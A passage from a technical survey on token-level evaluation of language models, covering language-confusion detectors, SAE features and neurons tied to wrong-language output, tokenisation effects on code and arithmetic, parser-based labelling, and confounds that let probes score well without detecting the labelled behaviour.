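The usual test for unwanted switching is the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. It covers 15 languages and checks replies both by line and by word. The fastText language identifier classifies each line of more than four words, because it is less precise on shorter lines. The word check depends on the script. In languages with a non-Latin script, such as Arabic and Korean, it searches for words from an English dictionary. The team removed capitalised entries from this dictionary because many are names or acronyms. In languages with a Latin script, the check looks only for characters from other scripts. This avoids mistaking the German "die" for an English word, but the check also can't find a real English word in a German sentence.

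Marchisio and colleagues also removed prompts about subjects such as American presidents and brands, because correct answers to these would trigger the word check. That makes the benchmark scores more reliable. A detector that monitors real users will receive such prompts, so its false positive rate will be higher than the benchmark suggests.

Other studies label the language of text at several levels. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) describes an evaluation that uses Unicode to label tokens and fastText to label lines and whole replies. With this method, a Japanese reply containing the acronym "AI" could have a token labelled as the wrong language but no line labelled that way.

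Choo and colleagues check the script of every character in a word, and run separate experiments that treat English as neutral or as an error. They prefer the neutral setting for realistic use, because English abbreviations and technical terms are common in many languages and often more precise. The detector also ignores units, web addresses, function names and words that begin with a capital letter. In a manual check of 10,937 flagged cases, nine were wrong.

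That is a precision of 99.9%, but the figure depends on what counts as an error. The team attributes the nine errors mainly to unusual emojis, which suggests that the check tested whether the characters were foreign, not whether a reader would object to them. The exemption for capital letters also casts doubt on the team's argument that the detector misses practically nothing because each character's script is fixed. Capitals usually mark names in English, but German capitalises every noun, so a Korean reply could contain the German word "Haus" ("house") without being flagged.

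### Inside the model before a switch

Nie and colleagues, whose token-swapping experiment appears in the first section, also examined Llama3-8B's activations at the position just before the first wrong-language token. They used fastText to find this token. They then used TunedLens, which converts the activation at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, and counted how many of the top ten candidates at each layer were English and how many were in the user's language.

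English candidates dominated in the early and middle layers, whether or not the reply went on to switch languages. Candidates in the right language overtook the English ones in the last few layers, but only in replies that stayed in that language.

The team again used fastText to classify the candidates, although each was a single token. In Portuguese, "a", "as", "do" and "no" are common words that also exist in English, so some of the counts must be unreliable. The pattern was similar in Arabic and Chinese, whose tokens are much easier to distinguish from English, so classification errors probably didn't cause it.

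Next, the researchers looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and its importance is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the wrong-language token $w$:

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid v + A + h) - \log p(w \mid A + h)$$

In this formula, $v$ is the neuron's contribution, $A$ is the layer's attention output, and $h$ is the activation from the previous layer. The most important neurons were concentrated in the final layers. The researchers then set 100 neurons to zero while the model wrote, and tried three ways of choosing them. The table gives averages over 14 languages.

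| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Those most often important at a switch | 35.8% |
| Those with the highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Those whose importance fell most in a multilingual version of the model | 77.8% |

Disabling 100 neurons chosen by frequency had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on which neurons are disabled. Together with the layer analysis, this is good evidence that late layers help cause the switches. Nie and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the edit matches multilingual training for most languages. Italian and Portuguese came close, at 95% and 97%. Japanese reached only 50% and Korean 40%, compared with 96% and 100% in the multilingual model.

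The edit only slightly reduced accuracy on two other multilingual tasks, from 46.4% to 44.9% on judging whether one sentence follows from another and from 98.4% to 98.2% on classifying reviews. Neither task requires the model to write an English term in a Turkish sentence or quote a foreign phrase. The team didn't test such legitimate switches, and a measure based on whole lines could easily miss a lost technical term. The edit may therefore suppress some English that belongs in the reply.

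### Separating mistakes from useful switches

*Language Confusion Gate* describes a small network that predicts which groups of languages are acceptable for the next token and blocks the others when necessary. The four groups are Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. For a token that encodes only part of a character, the researchers infer the group from the possible completions.

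They define a confusion point as a position where the tokens the model might sample include one in a different language from the previous token. A position can therefore count even if the model then writes in the correct language, whereas Nie and colleagues start from switches that appear in the text. "Python" in a Hebrew sentence also fits the definition, so it can't distinguish mistakes from useful switches.

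The researchers use test sentences whose human reference translations contain no Latin letters, so that any Latin letters in the model's translation can count as an error. They avoid the Language Confusion Benchmark because some of its prompts call for mixed languages and its detector can produce false positives.

This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but a reference translation shows only one acceptable choice. A translator may write a foreign surname in Thai letters while the model keeps the Latin spelling, which many readers would accept. The first section's finding that the wrong-language token often ranked first comes from these sentences. Some of those tokens may have been acceptable, in which case their high rank isn't surprising. Chinese characters are a clearer sign of error, since they rarely belong in Arabic, Hebrew or Thai text.

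The gate learns about useful switches from the model itself. At each position in the training text, the researchers list the model's most likely next tokens and mark a language group as acceptable if any token on the list belongs to it. If "Python" is a likely continuation of a Hebrew sentence, Latin script is acceptable there. Before making the list, they correct for a bias in the token scores. The score of token $i$ is

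$$\text{logit}_i = \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_i \rVert \cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{e}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's final activation and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the token's output vector. A token can score highly because its vector points in the right direction or because the vector is long. Suppose $\mathbf{h}$ has length 1, a Chinese token has length 1.2 and cosine 0.50, and a Thai token has length 1.0 and cosine 0.55. The Chinese token wins by 0.60 to 0.55, but if each score is divided by the vector's length, the Thai token wins by 0.55 to 0.50. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the longest 5% of vectors, compared with 0.14% of tokens in the group for less common languages.

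With the gate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with unwanted Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%. The share with unwanted Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, and translation quality didn't change.

The researchers tested legitimate switches on sentences where Latin letters can be appropriate. Human annotators picked out natural uses of English in Qwen3-8B's translations. The gate allowed 86.7% of these and would have blocked the other 13.3%. When the model wrote new translations with the gate in place, the share containing Latin letters fell from 46.34% to 25.90%. The share was 38.36% for human translations and 23.29% for Claude Sonnet 4's.

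If all the original uses had been legitimate and the gate had blocked 13.3% of them, the share would have fallen only to about 40%. Either many of the original uses were mistakes, or the gate blocks more legitimate English than the first test suggests. Human judgements of the uses that disappeared would show which. The researchers say that the gate preserves the ability to switch while making models more cautious. That is fair, but it is still uncertain how much legitimate English is lost as a result.

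The gate also can't detect an English word in a Spanish reply, because both languages are in the Latin group.

### Features for a script or a language

Researchers can also look for unwanted switches with SAE features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe an early example, a feature for Arabic script that they found in a one-layer model. To test it, they needed a reference label for every token, so they used the Unicode blocks that contain Arabic characters to estimate how much more likely each token was in Arabic script than in the data as a whole.

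Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of those on which the feature was active. This precision is far higher than the 9% in the earlier calculation, although the base rates are close. Even if the feature was active on every Arabic token, its false positive rate can't have been above about 0.03%. Precision was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5, so a study that counts any activity will get many more false positives than one with a higher threshold.

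The correlation between the feature and the reference label was 0.74. It was below 1 partly because the tokeniser splits some Arabic characters into two tokens. This feature is then usually active only on the second token, and a different feature is active on the first. Another feature is active instead on some uses of the prefix "al-" ("the"). If every token of an Arabic character has a positive label, these cases count as misses.

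Whether an activation is a false positive also depends on the feature's name. This feature is also active on Farsi and Urdu, which use Arabic script. Those activations are correct if the feature is called "Arabic script", but false positives if it is called "Arabic language". Unicode labels can't be used to distinguish these cases because they identify only the script.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features tied to one language. They ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through three models and scored each feature $s$ for each language $L$:

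$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

A feature's score for language $L$ is $\mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$, where $\mu_s^L$ is its average activation in that language and $\gamma_s^L$ is its average over the other nine. This second average can hide a strong response to one language. Suppose a feature averages 6 in French, 4 in Spanish and 0 in the other eight. Its French score is high, at $6 - 4/9 \approx 5.6$, even though a French detector based on it would also flag Spanish. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

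Deng and colleagues placed French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences to test whether these features respond to words or to context. The Spanish feature was more active on the nouns in these sentences than when they stood alone, and the French and Korean features were less active. The effect was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. This could help a detector ignore a borrowed word in a Spanish sentence. It also means that an inactive French feature doesn't prove that a word isn't French. The test used only five simple sentences per language, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary text.

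The researchers also removed the top two features for a language from the model's activations. Prediction errors rose much more in that language than in the others, which suggests that the model uses these features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports related results for features selected by another method. Activating them could shift the output towards their language, and counting how many were active worked as a language classifier.

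In a follow-up, *SASFT* (2025), Deng, Wan and colleagues from the same group applied this to unwanted switches into Chinese. On average, the Chinese feature's value rose before the first Chinese token. Subtracting the feature's direction just before that token made the switch less likely, while subtracting an English feature had little effect. This result is stronger evidence than the rise that the feature contributes to the switch. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the same pattern.

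Neither result shows that the feature would work as an alarm. To show that, we would need to know how often it rises when no switch follows. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even a few false alarms per hundred tokens would far outnumber the real warnings. The feature may also rise before a Chinese quotation that the user asked for, but the experiments did not test this because they used only questions whose ideal answers contain no Chinese.

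The group then fine-tuned models with a penalty on the features of unwanted languages. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of replies with unwanted Korean fell from 3.45% under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.73%. The penalty applies to all training text in other languages, so it could also discourage a Korean quotation in an English answer.

A feature may activate in several languages because it represents a concept they share. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found features for grammatical categories such as plural and past tense that respond across many languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 studied languages that mark it. If researchers see a plural feature only on English text and name it "English plural nouns", its activity on German plurals will count as a false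 positive because the name is too narrow.

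## Code and numbers, where tokens cut across syntax

Programming languages have their own tokens. To run or compile a program, a computer first splits it into grammar tokens, which include identifiers (the names of variables and functions), operators, keywords such as `return`, and literals such as numbers and quoted strings. `x+1` and `x + 1` both consist of an identifier, an operator and a literal, because spaces between grammar tokens usually have no meaning.

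A language model's tokeniser is based on frequency, not the programming language's grammar, so one token may hold part of a name, or the end of one grammar token and the start of the next. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which one tokeniser splits into ".factor" and "ial". With a space after the dot, the tokens are "." and " factorial". The space doesn't change what the program does, but a model that translated the original version incorrectly translated the program correctly once the space was added.

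The table applies the projection rules from the third section to an annotation on the identifier `factorial`.

| Text | Token | Characters inside | Any overlap | Majority | Full containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.factorial` | ".factor" | 6 of 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `.factorial` | "ial" | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `. factorial` | "." | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `. factorial` | " factorial" | 9 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

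Full containment labels only "ial" in the first version and nothing in the second. Trimming spaces before the comparison fixes the second version but not the first, where the extra character is the dot in ".factor". The any-overlap rule labels the whole identifier in both versions. But if the study also labels operators, the same rule marks ".factor" as an operator too, which puts the token in both classes. A study that compares the two classes should probably exclude such tokens.

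### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

Li and colleagues measured how much such differences matter. They tested nine models, a small, a medium and a large one from each of the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families. The eight benchmarks contain 1,546 problems in Java and Python, in which a model has to fix a bug, describe a program or translate it into the other language. Automated tests check the resulting code. (For descriptions, the model has to rebuild the program from its own description.)

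They then rewrote the input programs with 24 rules, one at a time. Six rules change the naming style, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and 18 insert spaces next to operators or brackets. Their main measure is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{problems whose result flips between pass and fail}}{\text{problems whose input the rule changes}}$$

If a rule changes 100 programs, and the model then fails six it used to pass and passes four it used to fail, accuracy falls by only two points, but sensitivity is 10% because ten results changed.

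Average sensitivity was 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules. Accuracy changed much less, with the average across models ranging from a loss of 2.90 points to a gain of 0.32, depending on the rule. The largest drop was for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on Java, which fell from 43.15% to 34.88% when every operator had a space after it. The largest model in each family was the least sensitive to spacing, but size made no significant difference for naming.

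Some rewrites also change how the tokeniser splits identifiers. Llama 3 splits `sortedLst` into " sorted", "L" and "st", and `sorted_lst` into " sorted" and "_lst". Li and colleagues grouped programs by whether the rewrite changed how at least one identifier was split. The table gives sensitivity in percent for the largest models.

| Model | Naming, same fragments | Naming, changed fragments | Spacing, same fragments | Spacing, changed fragments |
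|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8.13 | 11.21 | 7.24 | 11.89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.58 | 10.57 | 5.09 | 7.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 6.61 | 10.82 | 5.80 | 7.12 |

In every case, sensitivity is higher when an identifier's fragments change. Some of this gap may come from program length, since a longer program has more names that could change and more places for a rule to edit. Most of the sensitivity is present even when no identifier's fragments change.

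Rewriting also makes code rarer. In Python files on GitHub, Li and colleagues found `()` 78.1 million times and `( )` only 71,700 times. Adding this space was among the most disruptive changes, but it both breaks up a familiar token and gives the model a form that was rare in training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The rarity counts are also rough. In Python, a space between a dot and a name appeared 38% as often as the unspaced form, which is surprisingly common, probably because the search also matched the ends of sentences in comments.

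The team then compared activations in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before and after each rewrite, at the last token of every changed passage. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers and dropped at the last layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the problem originates in the early layers. The low starting value is weak evidence for this, because "ial" and " factorial" are different vocabulary entries with different input vectors, and their similarity would be low even if the rewrite did no harm. For two rules, including the one that produces `( )`, similarity stayed low in the middle layers too, so the model apparently represents those versions as different in meaning.

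If a probe has to recognise a name under several formattings, the best place to start is therefore the name's last token in the middle layers. Li and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on one formatting works on another.

The main lesson for token attribution is that a result found on one version of a program may not hold on an equivalent one. Repeating the analysis on reformatted copies is an easy way to check. The flips don't show which token caused them, since each rule edits every matching place in the program at once.

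### The same text in unusual tokens

Keeping the text fixed and changing only the tokens can rule out rare text as the cause. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* by feeding models valid but non-standard token sequences, such as " c" and "at" for " cat". The table shows the share of normal performance that three models kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks, few of which involve code.

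| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting identifiers into fragments evidently doesn't always hurt a model's understanding of code. In a task that involved choosing the right description of a program from four options, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 82.9% when it received the question as single characters instead of its usual tokens.

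These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who also found little change in average accuracy. Average accuracy can stay high while many individual answers flip. A more direct test would give a model the original `.factorial` tokenised as "." and "factorial", which changes the tokens without adding a rare space.

Models do detect when a word is split unusually. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat unusually split words, it succeeded 92.0% of the time. But when they asked it to tell a real misspelling from a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, it was right only 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A probe or SAE feature for typing errors could therefore activate on a correct identifier if an experiment splits it unusually.

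Experimenters can split a token by accident when they cut a program in two and tokenise the parts separately. In `def main():`, the last three characters are often a single token, `():`. A cut before the colon makes grammatical sense, but it leaves the model with a token sequence that it would never have encountered in training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, asked models to repeat a program and gave them the beginning of the copy. Llama-3.1-8B continued correctly 99.2% of the time if the beginning stopped at a token boundary, and 5.2% of the time if it stopped after a punctuation mark inside a token. Larger models did no better.

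Models can read unusual tokens fairly well but seldom write them. If a study cuts code just before a colon that is normally part of a longer token, and then measures surprisal, the colon will look very unexpected even though the grammar requires it. Moving the cut back to the previous token boundary avoids this.

### Merged punctuation and meaningful spaces

Tokenisers often merge punctuation in code with the text that follows it. Xu and colleagues found that the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 tokenisers do this to 68% of punctuation characters in Python. The figure for Gemma's tokeniser is 25%. These figures overstate the conflict with the grammar, because they also count the first character of operators such as `==` and the underscores in names such as `__init__`, where the grammar has no boundary.

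Studies that label tokens by their place in a program's syntax have to deal with tokens that span several syntactic elements. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) describes probes that predict each token's node type in the syntax tree, a diagram of how a program's parts fit together. This requires a single type for every token, but the token "():" contains two brackets and a colon. *Protocode* (2025) states that several tokens may belong to one leaf of the tree, but that one token never belongs to several leaves. Merged punctuation contradicts the second claim. Such a token needs either several labels or a label of its own, such as "mixed punctuation".

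Spaces cause the opposite problem in Python, where indentation determines which block a line belongs to. If a function should add up a list and then return the total, but its `return` line is indented by eight spaces instead of four, that line belongs to the loop and the function stops after the first item. The error consists entirely of spaces. GPT-4o's splitting pattern keeps seven of them together and attaches the eighth to "return". Trimming spaces from the annotation, which works well for names in prose, would delete this label. The any-overlap rule would keep it but also mark " return", a token that is the same in the correct program. Labels for code therefore need a separate rule for indentation.

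### How raters judged TokenHD's code labels

TokenHD, the error detector described earlier, also has labels for code, written by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Min and colleagues had people rate samples of the reference labels from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether the marked passages contain errors) and completeness (whether the major errors are marked).

| Material | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
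| Mathematics and science | 4.69 | 4.57 |
| Code | 4.40 | 4.69 |

Min and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy for code to unclear token boundaries rather than mistakes in finding the errors, which is plausible. If a program contains `while low < high:` and needs `<=`, the error is one symbol. The annotation prompt for code discourages quoting a single symbol unless it is the entire error, so one annotator might quote `<` and another the whole condition.

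The instructions may be part of the cause, though. The code prompt lets annotators quote a whole block if an error spans several lines, while the raters' rubric specifies the shortest span that contains the error. Raters who applied the rubric strictly would have marked down some wide spans that the prompt allowed. The prompt also counts a failure to handle empty input as an error. The missing check has no tokens to label, so the annotator has to label some other line, and raters could reasonably disagree about whether that line is wrong. These explanations can't be told apart using the ratings.

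The width of the spans could also affect detectors. A detector trained only on mathematics had a token F1 of 49.4% on contest problems from Code-Elo. Adding code to the training data raised this to 73.6%. Much of the gain presumably comes from learning what programming errors look like, but some may come from learning how much text annotators tend to mark in code.

### Digits at the equals sign

Similarly, a number token may hold one digit or several. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) shows that this difference can change what a probe finds at a given token. For `347 + 231 =`, a model that writes the whole answer as one token must produce "578" in one step, while a model that writes one digit per token needs only the "5" at that point and can compute the other digits later.

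The experimenters trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition and varied the input and output tokens separately, which gave four combinations. They wrote all numbers backwards, with the ones digit first, so that each digit of the sum depended only on digits the model could already use. They then trained linear probes on the activation at the equals sign to predict each digit of the sum.

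In models that wrote one digit at a time, the probes found the first digit but stayed near the 10% chance level for the other two. In models that wrote the whole number in one step, the probes could find all three digits by the last layer. How the models received the input made little difference. A researcher comparing the two kinds of model might conclude that only one kind plans its answer, when the difference comes from how much each had to produce in one step.

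The result is less clear when numbers are written in the normal order. The first digit of a sum may then depend on a carry from later digits, so even a model that outputs one digit at a time has to account for those digits before it outputs the first. The table gives last-layer probe accuracy for the models with single-digit output.

| Input tokens | Digit of the sum, in writing order | Backwards | Normal order |
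|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Second | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Single digits | Third | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Whole numbers | Second | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Whole numbers | Third | 0.18 | 0.56 |

Later digits became easier to find, as Baeumel and colleagues expected. But the two kinds of input now gave very different results, so input tokens can matter as well. They also matter in a full-sized model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the input digits in threes from the right instead of the left.

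A low probe score shows only that this type of probe couldn't find the information, which may still be present. Three-digit addition in tiny models may also be a poor guide to how large the effect is elsewhere. Still, a study that compares models on arithmetic should at least report how each one splits numbers. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how models split numbers, and 83 compared models that split them differently without saying so.

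### Ordinary words with technical meanings

On Unix systems, `kill` is a command that sends a signal to a running program, usually to stop it. `abort` ends a program or cancels an operation, and programmers often write about killing child processes. A word list for violence will flag all of these, and so may a probe whose training data contained no code. As with loanwords, these false positives go unnoticed if the test set doesn't include the kind of text they occur in, here code and writing about code.

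Excluding all code from the analysis would remove these errors but would also hide real cases. In `os.kill(pid, 9)`, "kill" is a function name, but in `print("I will kill you")` it is part of a message that someone may read as a threat. A comment such as "kill the child if it hangs" is ordinary English with a technical meaning, and an annotator has to read it in context.

Excluding only a programming language's fixed vocabulary can leave most of the code's tokens in the data. *Token Sugar* (2025) split a collection of Python code with GPT-4's tokeniser and found that syntax elements such as keywords and symbols made up only 25.5% of the tokens. The rest are presumably mostly names, literals, comments and spaces. `kill` is usually a name, so this exclusion would usually miss it.

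Detectors of unwanted language switching have the same problem. *From Where Words Come* (2026) points out that keywords are mostly English whatever language the programmer speaks, while comments and docstrings (descriptions in the code) may be in another language. Neither a Turkish comment in a Python program nor the English `return` below it is therefore a switch in itself. Whether the comment is in the wrong language depends on what the user asked for.

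Comments and docstrings also make SAE features harder to name. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature found in the small model SmolLM2-135M by a related method. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature is active inside Python docstrings. At lower values, it is active in a wider range of text that isn't code. Its automatic description mentions special characters and symbols but not docstrings. As with the Arabic-script feature, a researcher would need to set a threshold to call it a docstring feature.

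### Labels from a parser

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of code, and it can supply labels that depend only on that structure. For each grammar token, it can report the type and the exact start and end characters. Labelling then takes four steps:

1. Parse the complete program and record the type and position of each grammar token.
2. Label keywords, operators and identifiers by type where the study allows it.
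3. Send comments and string literals to an annotator, along with the surrounding code.
4. Project all the character positions onto the model's tokens.

Using a parser gives cleaner labels than searching for words, because it distinguishes `kill` as a function name from "kill" in a string. It also marks the exact extent of every docstring, which would provide reference labels for a feature like the one in SmolLM2-135M. But a parser can't detect threatening comments or incorrect algorithms.

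Li and colleagues used parser positions to make their rewrites. When they inserted a space, they moved every later position by one, so the identifier in `.factorial` went from 1–10 to 2–11. Their program also tracked which names it could safely change and which came from elsewhere, such as imported libraries. Hallucination studies could use the same distinction, because a new variable can have almost any name but an imported function has to exist.

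Projection still needs a rule for tokens that cross a boundary. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) describes a tool that gives such a token its highest-priority type, ranking identifiers above punctuation. The token ".factor" therefore counts as part of an identifier, and the dot has no token of its own. The tool can also combine token scores by expression, statement, line or block. Scoring the whole expression avoids having to decide where the dot belongs, but it doesn't show which part of the expression is responsible.

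Parsing can fail on incomplete or invalid code, as Esmaeili acknowledges. A monitor that checks a model's output as it is written may have only `total = sum(prices[` to parse. An open quotation mark is worse, since everything after it could be part of a string until another quotation mark closes it. Researchers building a training set can wait for the complete program before assigning labels. A probe trained on these labels doesn't need the parser when it is in use.

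Waiting doesn't help if the finished program is invalid. Discarding invalid programs would bias a study of coding errors by removing many of the programs that contain them. Some parsers can skip past a mistake and return a partial tree, though the types they assign near the mistake may be wrong. A study can instead use only the first stage of parsing, which splits the text into grammar tokens without building a tree. This usually works despite a missing colon or bracket, but not a missing quotation mark. People can then label the affected lines by hand, and the study can report how many programs needed this.

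## Scores that follow wording, position or length

A probe can score well without detecting the labelled behaviour, even when the labels are correct and attached to the right tokens. Suppose a test set of model-written biographies contains 100 years and 100 names, and the model invented 60 of the years but only 20 of the names. A rule that scores every year 1 and every name 0 has an AUROC of 0.71, although its scores don't depend on whether any year or name is true. On the years alone, its AUROC is 0.5.

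In this data, being a year is a confound, meaning a cue that correlates with the label but isn't the behaviour under study. For token labels, the common confounds are the token's identity, surrounding words and position, and the length of the text. Activations reflect most of these, so a probe can use them. Better annotation would reduce text-dependent label noise, but it doesn't help here because the labels are already right.

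### From a good score to a claim about the model

Researchers often reason that because a probe predicts the label, the model represents the behaviour. The argument needs four premises:

1. The probe predicts the label on new text.
2. The label is right about the behaviour.
3. The information is in the activations, and the probe didn't work it out for itself.
4. No other property that the activations encode would produce the same score.

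A linear probe that separates years from names satisfies the first three premises and fails the fourth. Testing it on more biographies from the same model doesn't expose the problem, because invented years are just as common there. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's activations to identify whether a question called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). The probe was 100% accurate on held-out questions. But the 250 questions of each type came from a separate benchmark, so a probe that detected the benchmark would do equally well. The abductive questions also had two answer options, while the others had four.

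The researchers then used regression to subtract everything in the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation, but the test can't establish this. Each type of reasoning had its own benchmark, so subtracting what the benchmark predicts also removes any linear trace of the type of reasoning. The experiment does show that the perfect score is not enough to conclude that the model represents types of reasoning, though it may still do so.

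Another option is to delete the cue from the text. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious requests fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed, which shows that the scores depended on those words. But a probe with no information left would score 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means the probes almost always ranked harmless requests as more malicious than malicious ones. The edited text must therefore still have contained a strong cue associated with the wrong label, and deleting words can itself introduce such a confound.

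### A length rule and the failing step

Position can mislead as badly as wording. A reasoning model may write dozens of steps before it gives a wrong answer, and a monitor would ideally identify the step that ruined the attempt. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can identify that step when Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters attempt hard mathematics problems.

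They defined the failing step by experiment. At roughly every second step, they had the model continue from that point between 4 and 16 times, and recorded the share $p_t$ of continuations that reached the right answer. The best rate at step $t$ or later is

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} p_{t'}$$

and the failing step is the first one where $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. If the rates at six successive checks are 0.75, 0.50, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0, the attempt failed at the fifth. All continuations from the third check went wrong too, but the attempt itself later reached a point from which a quarter succeeded.

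Generating continuations takes a lot of compute, so for some of the probes the team used a label that takes less, copying the verdict on the final answer to every step. If a 20-step attempt fails at step 14, all 20 steps get the label "incorrect", including 13 from which the model could still have succeeded. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the ideal probe for such labels estimates the probability of eventual success, given the activations so far. If 70 of 100 attempts with the same opening end correctly, the best score at that point is 0.7. This is a sensible forecast, but it doesn't mark any step as the mistake, so one has to infer the failing step from a drop in the score.

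Some of the final verdicts were also wrong. The grader rejected "true" when the reference answer was "yes", and it rejected correct answers to true-or-false questions when the reference answer was a letter. Correcting these labels changed the AUROC for predicting the final verdict by at most 0.004. The largest change the team reports is in one miss rate, which fell from 79.7% to 77.9%. The published results keep the original labels.

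A probe trained on the copied verdicts predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77 for the two models. The team had decided in advance that a probe must beat the best such baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and this probe did not meet that threshold.

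The team compared how well probes and a rule that uses only length could locate the failing step. Failing steps tend to come late in an attempt, with a median position 70% of the way through for the smaller model. The rule therefore predicts step $f(L-1)$, rounded, for an attempt of $L$ steps. With $f = 0.75$, it picks step 15 of 21. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the failing step. The next table covers three probes on the smaller model: a value probe trained on the continuation rates, a final-label probe trained on the copied verdicts, and a pointer probe trained on the failing step itself.

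| Probe and test cases | Probe hits | Length rule hits | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value and final-label probes, all 818 reference cases | 31.9–38.0% | 44.6% | 0 of 20 |
| Value probe, problems outside its training data | 34.0–36.4% | 48.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Final-label probe, the same problems | 30.4–34.2% | 48.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Pointer probe, 2,289 held-out cases | 45.2–46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |

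The 20 runs in the first row combine two probes, two sets of inputs and five random seeds. About two thirds of the cases in each run came from the value probe's own training data, which should have helped it, but it still did worse than the length rule. Without that comparison, a hit rate of 38% on attempts with many steps might look impressive.

The pointer probe's loss to the rule is much less clear. Its average deficit is well within sampling error, and the two disagreed on about a third of the cases, with each doing better on about half of those. When the team averaged five pointer probes, the combination beat the rule by 2.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), but the interval included zero under a different weighting of the training loss. The activations probably contain some information about the failing step beyond length, though these probes could not extract much.

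A token-alignment error may have hidden more of it. The team calculated where each step ended in the plain text, but then processed the texts in batches with padding at the start, which shifted every token. The probes therefore used activations from positions up to 512 tokens too early, and in about half of the attempts, the activation for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also uncertain because they depend on so few continuations. When Subhnil and colleagues labelled 815 of the reference failures a second time, 84 changed category. They think the uncertain labels matter more than the shifted positions, but confirming this would require rerunning the comparison with the right positions, which nobody has done.

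How a probe was trained can reverse its findings. Some failed attempts become hopeless partway through, while others could still have succeeded up to the end. For the larger model, when one attempt of each kind was paired at random, the probe trained on copied verdicts gave the hopeless attempt the higher score for correctness in 76% of pairs. A second probe, which used the same activations but was trained partly on continuation rates, did so in 40%.

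### Features for a single token

SAE features can follow wording too, because of how SAEs learn. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that an activation usually resembles the one the last few tokens would produce with no other context. Common tokens and phrases also dominate the training data, where some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. An SAE can therefore reduce its error most easily by giving common tokens their own features. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

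Their remedy was a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The SAE's reconstruction of an activation $\mathbf{a}$ at token $t$ becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{a}) + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

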